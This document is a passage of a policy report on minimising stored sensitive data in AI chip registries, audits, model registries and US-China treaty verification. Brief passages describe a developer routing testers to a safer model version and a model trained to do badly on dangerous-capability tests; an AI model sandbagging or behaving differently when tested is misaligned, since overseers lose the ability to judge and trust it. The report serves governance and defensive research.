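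BIS's most practical choice now is probably to leave sales records with the chipmakers and receive only yes-or-no location results. Both measures can start with existing software and need no new government database. A sealed registry would be a good later addition because it would let BIS hold chipmakers and owners to what they had declared.

### Who holds the signing keys

These designs leave less for a thief to read, but they depend on secret keys to sign location results, software and registry roots. A thief who steals a key can sign false records that pass the signature check as genuine.

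| Secret key | Normal use | What a thief could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chip's identity key | Proves which chip is answering | Make a decoy answer for that chip |
| Maker's certifying key | Vouches for the keys in all its chips | Give smuggled chips clean identities |
| Maker's software key | Approves updates | Install software that fakes the checks, on any chip of that type |
| Landmark server's key | Vouches for timings | Report a distant chip as near |
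| Custodian's key | Signs the registry's root | Pass off a false registry as the real one |

A stolen list describes the chips on one day and slowly goes out of date, but a thief who copies the custodian's key can keep making false records until somebody notices. That may take months, because the original key is still in place. If a thief copies the key in March and the custodian finds out in September, every root signed in those six months is suspect, and the custodian has to compare each one with copies held elsewhere.

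Something similar happened to the Commerce Department in 2023. Hackers who had obtained a Microsoft signing key used it to forge logins that Microsoft's systems accepted, which let them read the department's email.

BIS does not need to hold most of these keys. Makers already control the keys for chips and software, and a sealed registry's root can require signatures from several organisations. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, any three can approve a root, and each has a 5 percent chance of having its key stolen in a given year. The chance that at least three keys are stolen in the same year is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. This assumes the thefts are independent. Five keys on BIS's own networks would be much less safe, because many of its machines shared one administrator password.

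The landmark servers need a similar arrangement. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Nvidia runs the servers for its own system, so an intruder or dishonest employee there could make many chips pass the location check. A regulator could require chips to reply to two servers run by different operators, and investigate any large disagreement between the two results.

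Replacing a stolen software-signing key is difficult because the chips have to reject all software signed with the old key. Otherwise, a smuggler can reinstall an old version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that Nvidia's H100 appears to have some protection against such reinstallation, but that this protection is probably not secure enough, so a full solution may require new chips.

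### The danger of an off switch

Some proposals would go beyond tracking and let an authority stop chips from working. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would combine a global registry with hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. Another proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to run and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

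An off switch helps a weak record-keeper because a smuggled chip that can't get a new licence soon becomes useless wherever it is, so officials could collect less location data. But the licence key becomes far more valuable than any list of chips, because a thief who has it can keep smuggled chips running. If the chips also accept shutdown commands, the thief may be able to stop legally held ones too.

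At $30,000 each, the 2 million chips in the hypothetical registry are worth $60 billion. If a chip lasts four years, each day of a complete shutdown wastes about $41 million of hardware, not counting the work customers couldn't do. An intruder might be able to cause a shutdown without the key. If licences lasted 30 days and an attack stopped the licensing office for six weeks, as long as FinCEN's outage delayed some bank reports, every chip would stop before the office recovered. Licences of 90 days would prevent that, but they would let a smuggled chip run for up to three months.

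One off-switch design would also make a stolen key very hard to replace. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using less than 1 percent of its area. Each block would check licences against public keys written permanently into the chip at the factory. Neither an attacker nor the maker could change those keys, so if someone stole the matching private key, the chips would keep accepting licences the thief signed. Giving each chip several keys and requiring more than one signature would reduce this risk. Ansari judges that counting and limiting computation on the chip still needs research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years to spread widely.

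Buyers' suspicion is a problem even if nobody steals the key. In July 2025, according to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, including claims that someone could track or disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. CSIS and CNAS both mention the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the American government a way into private communications and provoked a backlash. A location check that can't disable anything is easier to defend, and Nvidia says its software is not a "kill switch".

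A government that goes ahead anyway should keep the registry and the off switch in different organisations, with no shared logins. An intruder who reached both could use the registry to choose a company or a country and then shut down only its chips.

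## Arranging audits and model registries so that little is stored

A chip registry has to be stored to be useful, but a regulator can learn most of what it needs from a developer's security plan by reading it once. Security plans are also among the records that would do the most harm if they leaked. Officials can examine a plan, a test result or even a model without keeping a copy, though every method of doing this makes it easier for a developer to hide something.

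### What governments can demand now

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can request documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and, in serious cases, ask a company to withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

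The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, the Commission wants evidence of how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models.

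The answers go to the Commission, whose systems intruders breached twice in early 2026. Detailed answers from 30 companies would give it the "roadmap" that Villasenor feared for many of the world's leading developers. More general answers would reveal much less, but would also leave the Commission little basis for judging whether the defences work.

The rules for examining a model leave the European Commission more choice about what to store. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask to use a model through a programming interface, or ask for access to the source code, the weights or the computers that run the model. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. But it does not have to take a copy, and it can specify the technical means of access in each decision.

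Under the same regulation, the Commission must assess whether outside experts have adequate security procedures before appointing them to test a model. The experts must protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of what they see, as Article 78 of the AI Act requires, and the Commission can dismiss any who fail to protect confidential material. These duties discourage officials and experts from leaking information, but they don't stop an intruder from stealing it.

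If the Commission moves to fine a company, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can also normally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies. The Commission must limit how many people get this access and can make them read the file at its own offices. It also has a reason to keep evidence for a long time, because it has five years to impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

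American arrangements are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditor reports to the directors, so the documents stay with the company and the auditor it hires. An intruder at a government agency would find no audit reports, but the government would learn only what the companies chose to tell it.

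The six companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The government sees models directly in the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order, but it had not published the framework for these reviews by early September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to release it. Individual tests can reasonably stay secret, but unless the framework is public, outsiders cannot judge how long agencies keep the results or whether they ever take a copy of the weights.

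### Why a company's word is not enough

The simplest way to store little information is to let each developer certify that it meets a standard. The best evidence on how well this works is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND that compares American security regimes in fields such as health care, nuclear power, chemicals, defence contracting and payment cards.

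Self-certification worked poorly in two cases. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When it audited a sample of organisations, it found many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors certify their own computer security until auditors examined a sample in 2019 and found missing login protections and poorly protected files. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

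Outside checks can also fail. Companies that handle payment cards use scanning tools to show that they have no known security flaws, but researchers found that some scanners missed such flaws, so some companies with serious unfixed flaws received certificates.

These findings show that self-reports were unreliable, but they don't show which alternative is best. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regimes produced the strongest security because too little data was public. The health care failures may also partly reflect inexperience, since small providers struggled to assess their own risks. A leading AI developer has a professional security team, so it is less likely to overlook a basic safeguard, but it has more to lose by admitting a weakness.

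An AI regulator would have far fewer organisations to oversee than the health department. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the department had 60 investigators. The AI Office sent its August requests to a little over 30 companies, and Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. With those numbers, the office could examine every developer instead of a small sample.

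The type of security standard affects how much sensitive documentation a regime creates. The payment-card rules mostly tell companies which controls to use, so an auditor can record most results as yes or no. The chemical-security programme set 18 goals and let each site choose how to meet them. Sites then had to explain their choices in writing, which is why CISA had a database of their weaknesses and defences that intruders got close to in 2024.

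Prescriptive rules are easier to check without storing much, but Mitch and colleagues warn that they can encourage companies to tick boxes instead of thinking about security. Standards for protecting AI models are also still developing, so a fixed list would soon be out of date. An AI regulator will probably need some flexible goals, and therefore officials who can read and judge a detailed plan, though they don't necessarily need to keep it.

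### Six forms of access

The table compares ways to examine a developer, assuming that the government wants to know about both its models and its security.

| Arrangement | What the government stores | Cost in independence or depth | How a developer could hide a problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full submission | Everything | Little, but a breach does the most harm | Bury it in thousands of pages |
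| Summary, with details kept by the company | A few pages | Officials see only what the company chose to write | Leave it out, or rewrite the details later |
| Reading on the company's premises | Officials' notes | Limited time, and no help from absent colleagues | Keep awkward files out of the room |
| Testing through a company-run interface | Questions and answers | No view of the model's inner workings | Recognise the testers and give them a safer version |
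| Testing on classified government systems | Results, and the weights until it deletes them | Few testers have clearance | Supply a different version from the one it releases |
| Private auditor who reports only conclusions | A page or two | Officials can't check the reasoning | Choose a lenient auditor or narrow the audit |

Full submission has an advantage over the other options because officials can reread a document that seemed harmless when it was filed but may look very different after an accident. A regulator that returns documents can preserve most of this advantage if the company keeps the originals and files a cryptographic commitment to each, as chip owners would in a sealed registry. The rules should penalise a missing document as heavily as a false one.

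Reading security plans on the company's premises would work well and needn't take many people. If two officials spent five days a year at each of 30 companies, the visits would take 300 working days, or about 3 percent of the time of 40 staff who each work 220 days a year. However, few of the 40 may be security specialists, and the AI Office has other duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. WSGR Data Advisor's list of the office's powers doesn't include entering a company's offices, so the AI Office might have to offer on-site reading as an alternative to a formal demand for documents. Most developers would probably prefer on-site reading.

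Officials who read a company's security file on site can still create a second one on an ordinary government network if they type detailed notes and email them to colleagues. Even careful inspectors make mistakes, as two IAEA inspectors did when they carried pages about the Fordow plant back to Vienna. The regulator should therefore have officials write their notes on a company machine and leave with only a signed decision that both sides have checked for sensitive details.

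An interface lets officials test a model while the weights stay with the developer. But the developer runs the interface and can see who is asking, so it could route the testers to a more cautious version, or read their questions and train the model to refuse only those. Officials can counter the rerouting by sending some of the same questions from ordinary customer accounts. The EU regulation counters the selective training by allowing the Commission to make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access.

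Switching off the logs creates a security problem, because if an intruder steals an evaluator's login, the developer's security team can't see what the intruder does, and that login may give as much access as an employee's. A better rule would hide the content of the questions but record how much data leaves. If a test has 2,000 questions with answers of 4 kilobytes each, the answers total 8 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, or 125,000 times as much. An alarm on data volume could distinguish the two without revealing the questions. The regulation seems to permit this, because it allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

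Governments have a stronger reason to use their own classified systems when the test questions are secret. An official testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may be unable to type the most informative questions into a company's website. But if the government copies the model's weights onto its own machines, it then holds the only record in the inventory whose theft is rated "severe". It could avoid keeping the weights by running the test on a computer with no outside connection and erasing the copy afterwards. A copy that exists for 30 days a year is exposed for about a twelfth as long as a permanent one.

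Officials also need to know that they tested the model the public will use. The developer can hash the weights at the time of the test and again at release. A computer reading a gigabyte per second can get through a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If the hashes differ, the weights have changed, though honest developers also change weights often. The hashes do not cover the filters and instructions that surround a model, which can alter its behaviour a great deal.

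### Auditors who report only conclusions

A private auditor can spend months inside a company and send the regulator one page. How much that page is worth depends on whether the auditor is willing to report bad news. Suppose one developer in five has a serious weakness. An honest auditor finds 80 percent of these weaknesses and never faults a sound developer. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a serious weakness is then

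(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = about 5 percent

compared with 20 percent before the audit. If the auditor wants to keep its client and stays silent about half of what it finds, the chance is 13 percent. The clean report still carries some information, but much less than the regulator probably thinks.

The Accord lets each company hire its own auditor. Under the EU regulation, the Commission chooses the expert and considers the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, which should reduce the pressure on the expert to be lenient. A regulator that must rely on company-hired auditors can repeat some of their audits. If it repeats one in five, chosen at random, an auditor that hid weaknesses at three clients has a 49 percent chance of having at least one of those audits repeated (1 − 0.8³).

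Auditors are also targets for thieves. If one firm audited all six of the Accord's signatories and had a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, a single intrusion could expose all six. If each company used a different firm with the same risk, the chance of at least one breach would rise to 26 percent, but each breach would expose only one company. The expected number of companies exposed is 0.3 a year in both cases. Using separate firms prevents a single breach from exposing all six companies, and auditors who leave their working papers on the client's machines reduce the loss under either arrangement.

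### Worked example: a report on protecting model weights

Suppose a developer has a 60-page report on how it protects its weights, with 200 factual statements that someone could check. An auditor has tested the defences with a simulated attack and added the results. The contents might be divided like this:

| Contents | Who sees them | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The security standard, the audit date and the auditor's conclusion | Regulator stores | A capable attacker would guess most of it |
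| How long the developer took to notice the simulated attack, and whether the auditors reached the weights | Regulator stores | It measures performance without describing a route |
| A commitment to the full report | Regulator stores | It reveals nothing and exposes later changes |
| The design of access controls and limits on copying | Regulator reads and returns | Officials must judge it, but a thief could use it |
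| Staff vetting and past security incidents | Regulator reads and returns | They show whether the rules work in practice |
| Network diagrams and names of people who can reach the weights | Only the auditor sees | Officials rarely need this much detail |
| Unrepaired flaws and the steps of the simulated attack | Only the auditor sees | A thief could use them at once |

The stored part would fill about two pages. The company keeps the rest, as it would without regulation, so the audit need not create a new copy elsewhere.

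Two officials then visit the company. They can't verify all 200 statements, so they pick 30 at random and ask staff to demonstrate each one immediately. If ten of the 200 are false, the officials have an 81 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. They choose on the spot because a company that knew the 30 in advance could fix those and ignore the others. Officials can also find failures in a demonstration that they would miss by reading. The security plan for one BIS network required detection software, and anyone who had asked to see it running would have discovered that it was missing.

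Suppose the auditor finds a serious flaw that would let an employee copy the weights. The regulator needs to know that the flaw exists and when the company must repair it, but not how it works. The regulator could record "one serious flaw, repair due in 30 days", and the auditor would test the repair and report the result.

Even that short record shows a thief which developer to attack this month, and so would a long detection time in the simulated attack. The regulator could ask the auditor to hold both facts until the deadline and report only if the company missed it. That gives a thief less to read, but officials wouldn't know about a dangerous flaw for 30 days and would depend on the auditor to alert them. If a flaw could expose a leading model, the auditor should probably tell a named official in person straight away, with nothing in the file.

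A missed deadline could lead to a fine, and a regulator can't prove its case with documents it has given back. When a company misses a deadline, the regulator should order it to preserve the full report. The regulator should then check the report against the commitment and copy only the pages it intends to cite. Most reports will never reach that stage. If 30 developers each filed one report a year and the regulator kept them all for five years, it would hold 150. If it kept each one only for a two-month review, it would hold five at a time on average, and if it read them on site, it would hold none.

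This division has a drawback that grows with time. Officials who see a plan for two days learn less than those who can study 30 plans side by side, and may not notice that every developer relies on the same vulnerable supplier. The auditors could look for such patterns and publish them without naming companies, but only if one body sees several developers' plans.

### A registry with few fields

A model registry has to last longer than an audit, so the regulator can't hand the entries back. But the regulator can store fewer details than McKernon and colleagues proposed, especially before a model's release, when most of those details are worth more to a thief.

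Before release, a registry entry could contain the developer's name, a contact, the expected release date and a broad range for training compute, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Officials don't need a more exact figure to check whether a model is over a legal threshold. The developer would file a commitment to the other details, such as the model's size and architecture, and reveal them on release, or earlier if officials had a specific reason to ask. Test results could appear as a pass or fail for each type of danger, and only the testers would keep the questions that defeated the model's safeguards.

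A developer could exploit the ranges by reporting 9 × 10^25 operations for a model that used twice as many, or it might never register the model at all. Storing more details about registered models wouldn't help officials find an unregistered one, so they need evidence from outside the registry. If chip records show which companies have clusters big enough to train such models, officials could ask each company what it trained in a given quarter and compare the answers with the registry.

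## Verifying a treaty between states that cannot trust each other's security

A domestic regulator can fine a company that hides a model, but a state that suspects its treaty partner of hiding one can only investigate further or leave the treaty. The United States and China don't yet have an AI agreement that would test this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their leaders later agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Under a limit on training large models, by contrast, each country would want evidence that the other was complying.

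### Planning for a hacked inspectorate

Rivals in arms control expect to spy on each other, and their treaties partly allow it. The treaty that limited American and Soviet anti-missile systems required each party to use "national technical means of verification", such as satellites and intercepted signals, and not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows that language. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists intelligence work, including cyber operations, as one of six layers of verification. A state might therefore regard breaking into the inspectorate, the body that checks compliance, as ordinary verification.

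In 2018, Russian intelligence officers tried to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague of which Russia was a member. The OPCW was then identifying the poison used against a former Russian spy in England. The Moscow Times reports that four Russians arrived on April 10, and that the Dutch caught them with spying equipment in a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch Ministry of Defence says in *Russian cyber operation disrupted* that its agents stopped the operation on April 13 with British help.

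The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* adds that the officers planned to travel on to Spiez in Switzerland, where the OPCW had a designated laboratory. A thief who can't get a file from headquarters can try the laboratory, and an AI inspectorate would also have contractors and partner institutes that a thief could target.

OPCW (2018) noted that the Netherlands, as host, was responsible for protecting the OPCW's headquarters. An AI inspectorate would also depend on its host's counter-intelligence service, so neutrality should not be the only reason for choosing a host. But the Dutch could catch the team that tried to hack the OPCW because it came to The Hague, and a host has much less to find when hackers work from their own country.

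When several bodies hold the same file, the least secure one largely determines the risk. Under the draft treaty, declarations, registers, monitoring data and inspection results would support separate American and Chinese checking, so the inspectorate and both governments would probably hold much of the same material. Suppose their yearly chances of a breach are 2, 5 and 10 percent. The chance that at least one loses the file is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90), or 16 percent a year. Halving the most secure holder's risk lowers the total only to 15 percent, while halving the least secure holder's risk lowers it to 12 percent. Neither state can make the other improve its security, but each has more control over what it puts in the file.

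### What each method leaves in the files

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers three tasks: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not running a prohibited training job, and confirming that a tested model is the real one. The inspectorate would end up with very different records depending on the method. The readiness ratings below mostly follow Ansari, who calls a method "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

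| Method | What the inspectorate would store | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Owners, sites and counts | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | Counts, camera footage and inspectors' notes | Usable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | A region and date for each chip | Near-term in software |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Names of informants and what they said | Usable now |
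| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Wiring plans and inspection results | Near-term with external equipment |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Hashes of the records, and whether the results matched | Needs research |
| Hashing traffic in and out of a data centre | Hashes and times | Designed but not built |
| Trusted execution environments | Signed test results | Pilots exist; treaty use needs research |
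| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Signed statements of compliance | Needs research |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is encouraging for a treaty that has to start soon, but physical access produces notes and footage, which hackers would obtain if they breached the inspectorate.

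Whistleblowing has the same problem in a more dangerous form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a state send many of its AI workers on short visits of equal length to a building the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell who reported a violation. Anyone who stole the interview files would still learn who the informants were, so the inspectorate should keep their names off its network entirely, even if that makes reports harder to follow up.

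Inspectors would need little secret information to verify limits on data links. Under such a limit, a group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the traffic of a training run spread over thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

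### Accounting for nearly every chip-hour

Inspectors who can't watch a computation directly can ask the operator to account for its chips' time. The operator declares its jobs, and a trusted computer reruns random pieces of them to see whether the results match. Inspectors then check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a prohibited run.

The share of computing that inspectors must account for depends heavily on whether a state can spread one training run over many sites. At an H100's speed and 30 percent utilisation, training with 10^26 operations takes about 93 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could rule out a hidden run there by accounting for about 90 percent of them. If a country with 2 million chips could link its sites, inspectors would have to account for about 99.5 percent of its 17.5 billion chip-hours a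 year.

The rerun also needs the original data, which may include customers' medical records or classified material. Leaving the data with the operator protects it from a breach of the inspectorate, but the operator then has a larger store to defend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping the data for only a few days, or keeping a sample that the inspectors choose blindly from a list of hashes. Storing the data would cost roughly 0.01 percent as much as running the model on it, or less.

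### How a trusted execution environment works

Suppose one state wants to test whether its rival's model can help someone build a biological weapon. It doesn't want to reveal its questions, and the rival won't hand over the weights. A trusted execution environment could run the test as follows:

1. Both states read and approve the test program.
2. The chip starts up and checks that its basic software carries an approved signature. This is called secure boot.
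3. The chip hashes the test program and signs the hash with a secret key built into it at the factory. Both states check the signature, which tells them that the approved program is running on a genuine chip.
4. One state sends its questions and the other its weights, both encrypted so that only that program on that chip can unlock them.
5. The program runs the test in the protected part of the chip and releases only the agreed result, such as pass or fail.
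6. The chip signs the result, and the inspectorate files it.

The model's owner may fear that hidden questions are designed to extract the weights. Limiting the output to pass or fail removes most of this risk, because 1,000 tests would release 1,000 bits, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 8 trillion bits. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

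The parties in the pilot wanted it to work. In a treaty, the party under suspicion is the chip's owner, who is harder to defend against than an outside hacker. A hacker has to get in through a network without being noticed, while an owner has the chip in its own building and can measure it, open it, and destroy a hundred others for practice without interruption. Ansari notes that the makers of these systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Researchers, some with small budgets, have repeatedly defeated hardware security features sold by leading companies.

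Even so, a state laboratory that can break one chip can't easily break 100,000. Suppose it has secretly altered 50 of the 100,000 chips at a site. If inspectors choose eight at random for a test, the chance that they pick even one altered chip is only 0.4 percent. An owner allowed to choose the eight could supply altered ones every time.

Random selection doesn't help if someone built a backdoor into every chip. China would have to trust keys that an American company put into Nvidia chips, and the United States would have to trust the keys in Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sharing detailed chip designs and scanning finished chips to see whether they match, but doing this at scale still needs research.

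Protected environments on AI chips are also limited in the size of job they can handle. Ansari reported in April 2026 that they did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, so they suited small tests better than whole training runs.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another approach puts a second, simpler processor in the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls it a guarantee processor. It sits between the chip and everything outside, with access to the data going in and out. Both states could inspect its design, which would be open source.

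The guarantee processors in a data centre would combine their records in encrypted form and release a broad claim, such as that training a model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The inspectorate would not learn the exact number, the model's design or its purpose. If someone opened an enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign claims, and could also destroy the chip. The design keeps this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

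The same proposal would allow regular compulsory software updates, perhaps every three months, and block any chip that missed one. This would let the states repair flaws and change the rules. But, as with licences that expire, an attack on the inspectorate could stop compliant chips too. Rivals would be safer if a late update triggered an inspection instead of a block.

The physical enclosure is the least certain part. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that experts can check software and circuit designs after the fact, but that physical defences are much harder to verify and may not be good enough for a major treaty. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), nobody has publicly broken the enclosures made by IBM and Private Machines, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by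 a state.

A treaty may not need an unbreakable enclosure. Ansari argues for a lower standard, under which tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find later, as in nuclear inspections. This is more realistic, but inspectors still have to visit sites, and someone has to keep a list of those sites. Millions of existing chips also lack the device. A state could keep a stock of these chips for prohibited work unless the treaty required it to add the device or retire the chips.

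### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result. The factory sensor used under the missile treaty of the 1980s worked similarly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a building that in effect serves as an information barrier. The inspectors supply and guard a small cluster of computers in an inner room, so they can trust its results. The inspected state controls the outer room. It blocks radio signals and stray cables, watches the operators' screens and searches people for storage devices as they leave. The state's models and data can go in, but only the agreed result comes out. The design doesn't depend on the security of the owner's chips, because each side uses guards it already trusts.

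In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide what data to send into such a sealed facility. Their device would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre and give the inspectors only the hashes. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so that the operator could confirm nothing else was leaving. The operator would keep the data and, when the inspectors challenged a hash, would have to send the matching data to the sealed facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one.

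A thief who breached the inspectorate would get the hashes and their timestamps, which might show when a data centre was busy but not what it was doing. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out over the cables, but it would not prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone carrying the results out, since a trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

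Missiles are a poor comparison because a missile can't change its shape when it passes a sensor, whereas a developer might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this a very difficult open problem. The tests would also change as models improved, and the two states would have to agree on each new program.

### Reading the evidence where it is

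Nuclear inspectors have a simpler way to limit how much information could leak from their headquarters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how IAEA inspectors can read a monitoring device's log at the site, under the owner's supervision, instead of having the device transmit it. The owner may open a random sample of the devices to check for hidden functions. In nuclear arms control generally, the host's staff accompany inspectors throughout a visit.

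An AI treaty could copy all of this for power meters and cameras. The risk at headquarters would remain, since inspectors must record their findings, and the IAEA believes that Iran obtained some of the agency's confidential documents. The method also works less well for computation than for uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium, and handling it leaves traces that a laboratory can find much later. A computation leaves no trace once the operator deletes the records, and the logs of a large training run are far too long for inspectors to read, so they would need a trusted computer on site to analyse them.

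### Declarations opened in stages

States that fear giving an enemy a target list often refuse to declare anything. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) notes that most are reluctant even to give a starting count of their nuclear warheads. Cryptographic escrow lets a state commit to a full declaration at the start but reveal it piece by piece.

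*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how the method would work for North Korea. A grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, covers the map, and North Korea would seal an entry for every point, including the empty ones. The entries form a hash tree like the one for a sealed chip registry, and the single code at the top is short enough to write on a piece of paper. North Korea would hand over that code at the start. Before each inspection, it would open the entry for one site, which would reveal nothing about the others.

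Each entry can have layers. The outer layer might give a site's location and type, and an inner layer might give its inventory, which the state reveals only when inspectors are about to arrive. For a data centre, the layers could be the address, the number of chips and the customers' names.

Sealing the empty points lets the other side challenge an omission. If American satellites detected suspicious activity, the United States could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that point. If it had declared the site, inspectors could visit later. If the entry was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection. North Korea would therefore have a reason to declare everything at the start.

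Rivals may distrust each other's choice of hash function, particularly now that American officials have warned that AI discoveries threaten encryption. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the scheme stays secure if either function does. The states could also renew their commitments with newer functions, though a rival could still attack any old commitments it had kept.

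Escrow suits data centres less well than missile bases. The North Korean plan assumes that weapons stay where they are and that satellite images would show if they moved. A few trucks can move thousands of chips, and satellite images couldn't distinguish those trucks from other deliveries. The state would therefore have to file a new sealed declaration at regular intervals, each including the hash of the previous one, so that it couldn't change earlier declarations.

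The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using sealed declarations to show that missile silos are empty. A public random number would determine which silos to check by satellite. Satellites cannot see inside a data centre, so each declaration entry opened for checking would require a site visit.

### Two states, 400 sites each, and a breach in year three

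Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 operations. Each has 2 million chips and 400 sites, as in the hypothetical registry. Both states report to a joint inspectorate, which tells each one only whether the other is complying. At the end of the third year, intruders copy all of the inspectorate's data.

The result depends on what the states filed. In the staged case, assume each state opens 40 sites a year and the inspectorate keeps the opened entries. In the compliance-only case, hardware at each site reports pass or fail once a month, and inspectors visit 20 sites a year in each state to look for tampering.

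| | Open declarations | Staged escrow | Compliance-only reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites exposed, of 800 | 800 | 240 | 120, if inspectors keep the addresses they visit |
| Chip counts exposed | All 4 million chips | 1.2 million chips if random; 3.5 million if largest sites first | None, unless inspectors record them |
| Other losses | Owners, inspection notes and suspicions | The same, for opened sites | 28,800 results, or 3.6 kilobytes |
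| What stays secret | Almost nothing | 560 sealed sites | Most sites, and all models and exact workloads |
| Readiness | Usable now | Standard cryptography, but still a proposal for treaties | Years of research |

Open declarations can be reasonable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and relied on deterrence to prevent an attack. If the two states in the example had exchanged their lists directly, the rival would already have the list and would gain only the inspectors' notes from the breach. But other governments and criminals would gain the whole list, and many of the sites would belong to companies with ordinary guards.

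With escrow, the order in which entries are opened matters as much as the number of sites. If four of a state's 400 entries are false and inspectors choose at random, they have a 76 percent chance of opening at least one false entry within three years. If the state chooses, it can leave the false ones until last. Opening the largest sites first would cover 87 percent of the chips within three years, but it would expose all 90 middle-sized sites, which a rival might not have found. A reasonable compromise is to open the ten largest immediately, since foreign spies probably know about them, and choose 110 of the others at random. That covers about 64 percent of the chips.

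After the breach, a state can also stop opening entries until the inspectorate repairs its security. Its original declaration would still bind it, so inspections could resume without a new one. If the inspectorate had deleted each site's details after a year, the intruders would have found about 80 sites instead of 240.

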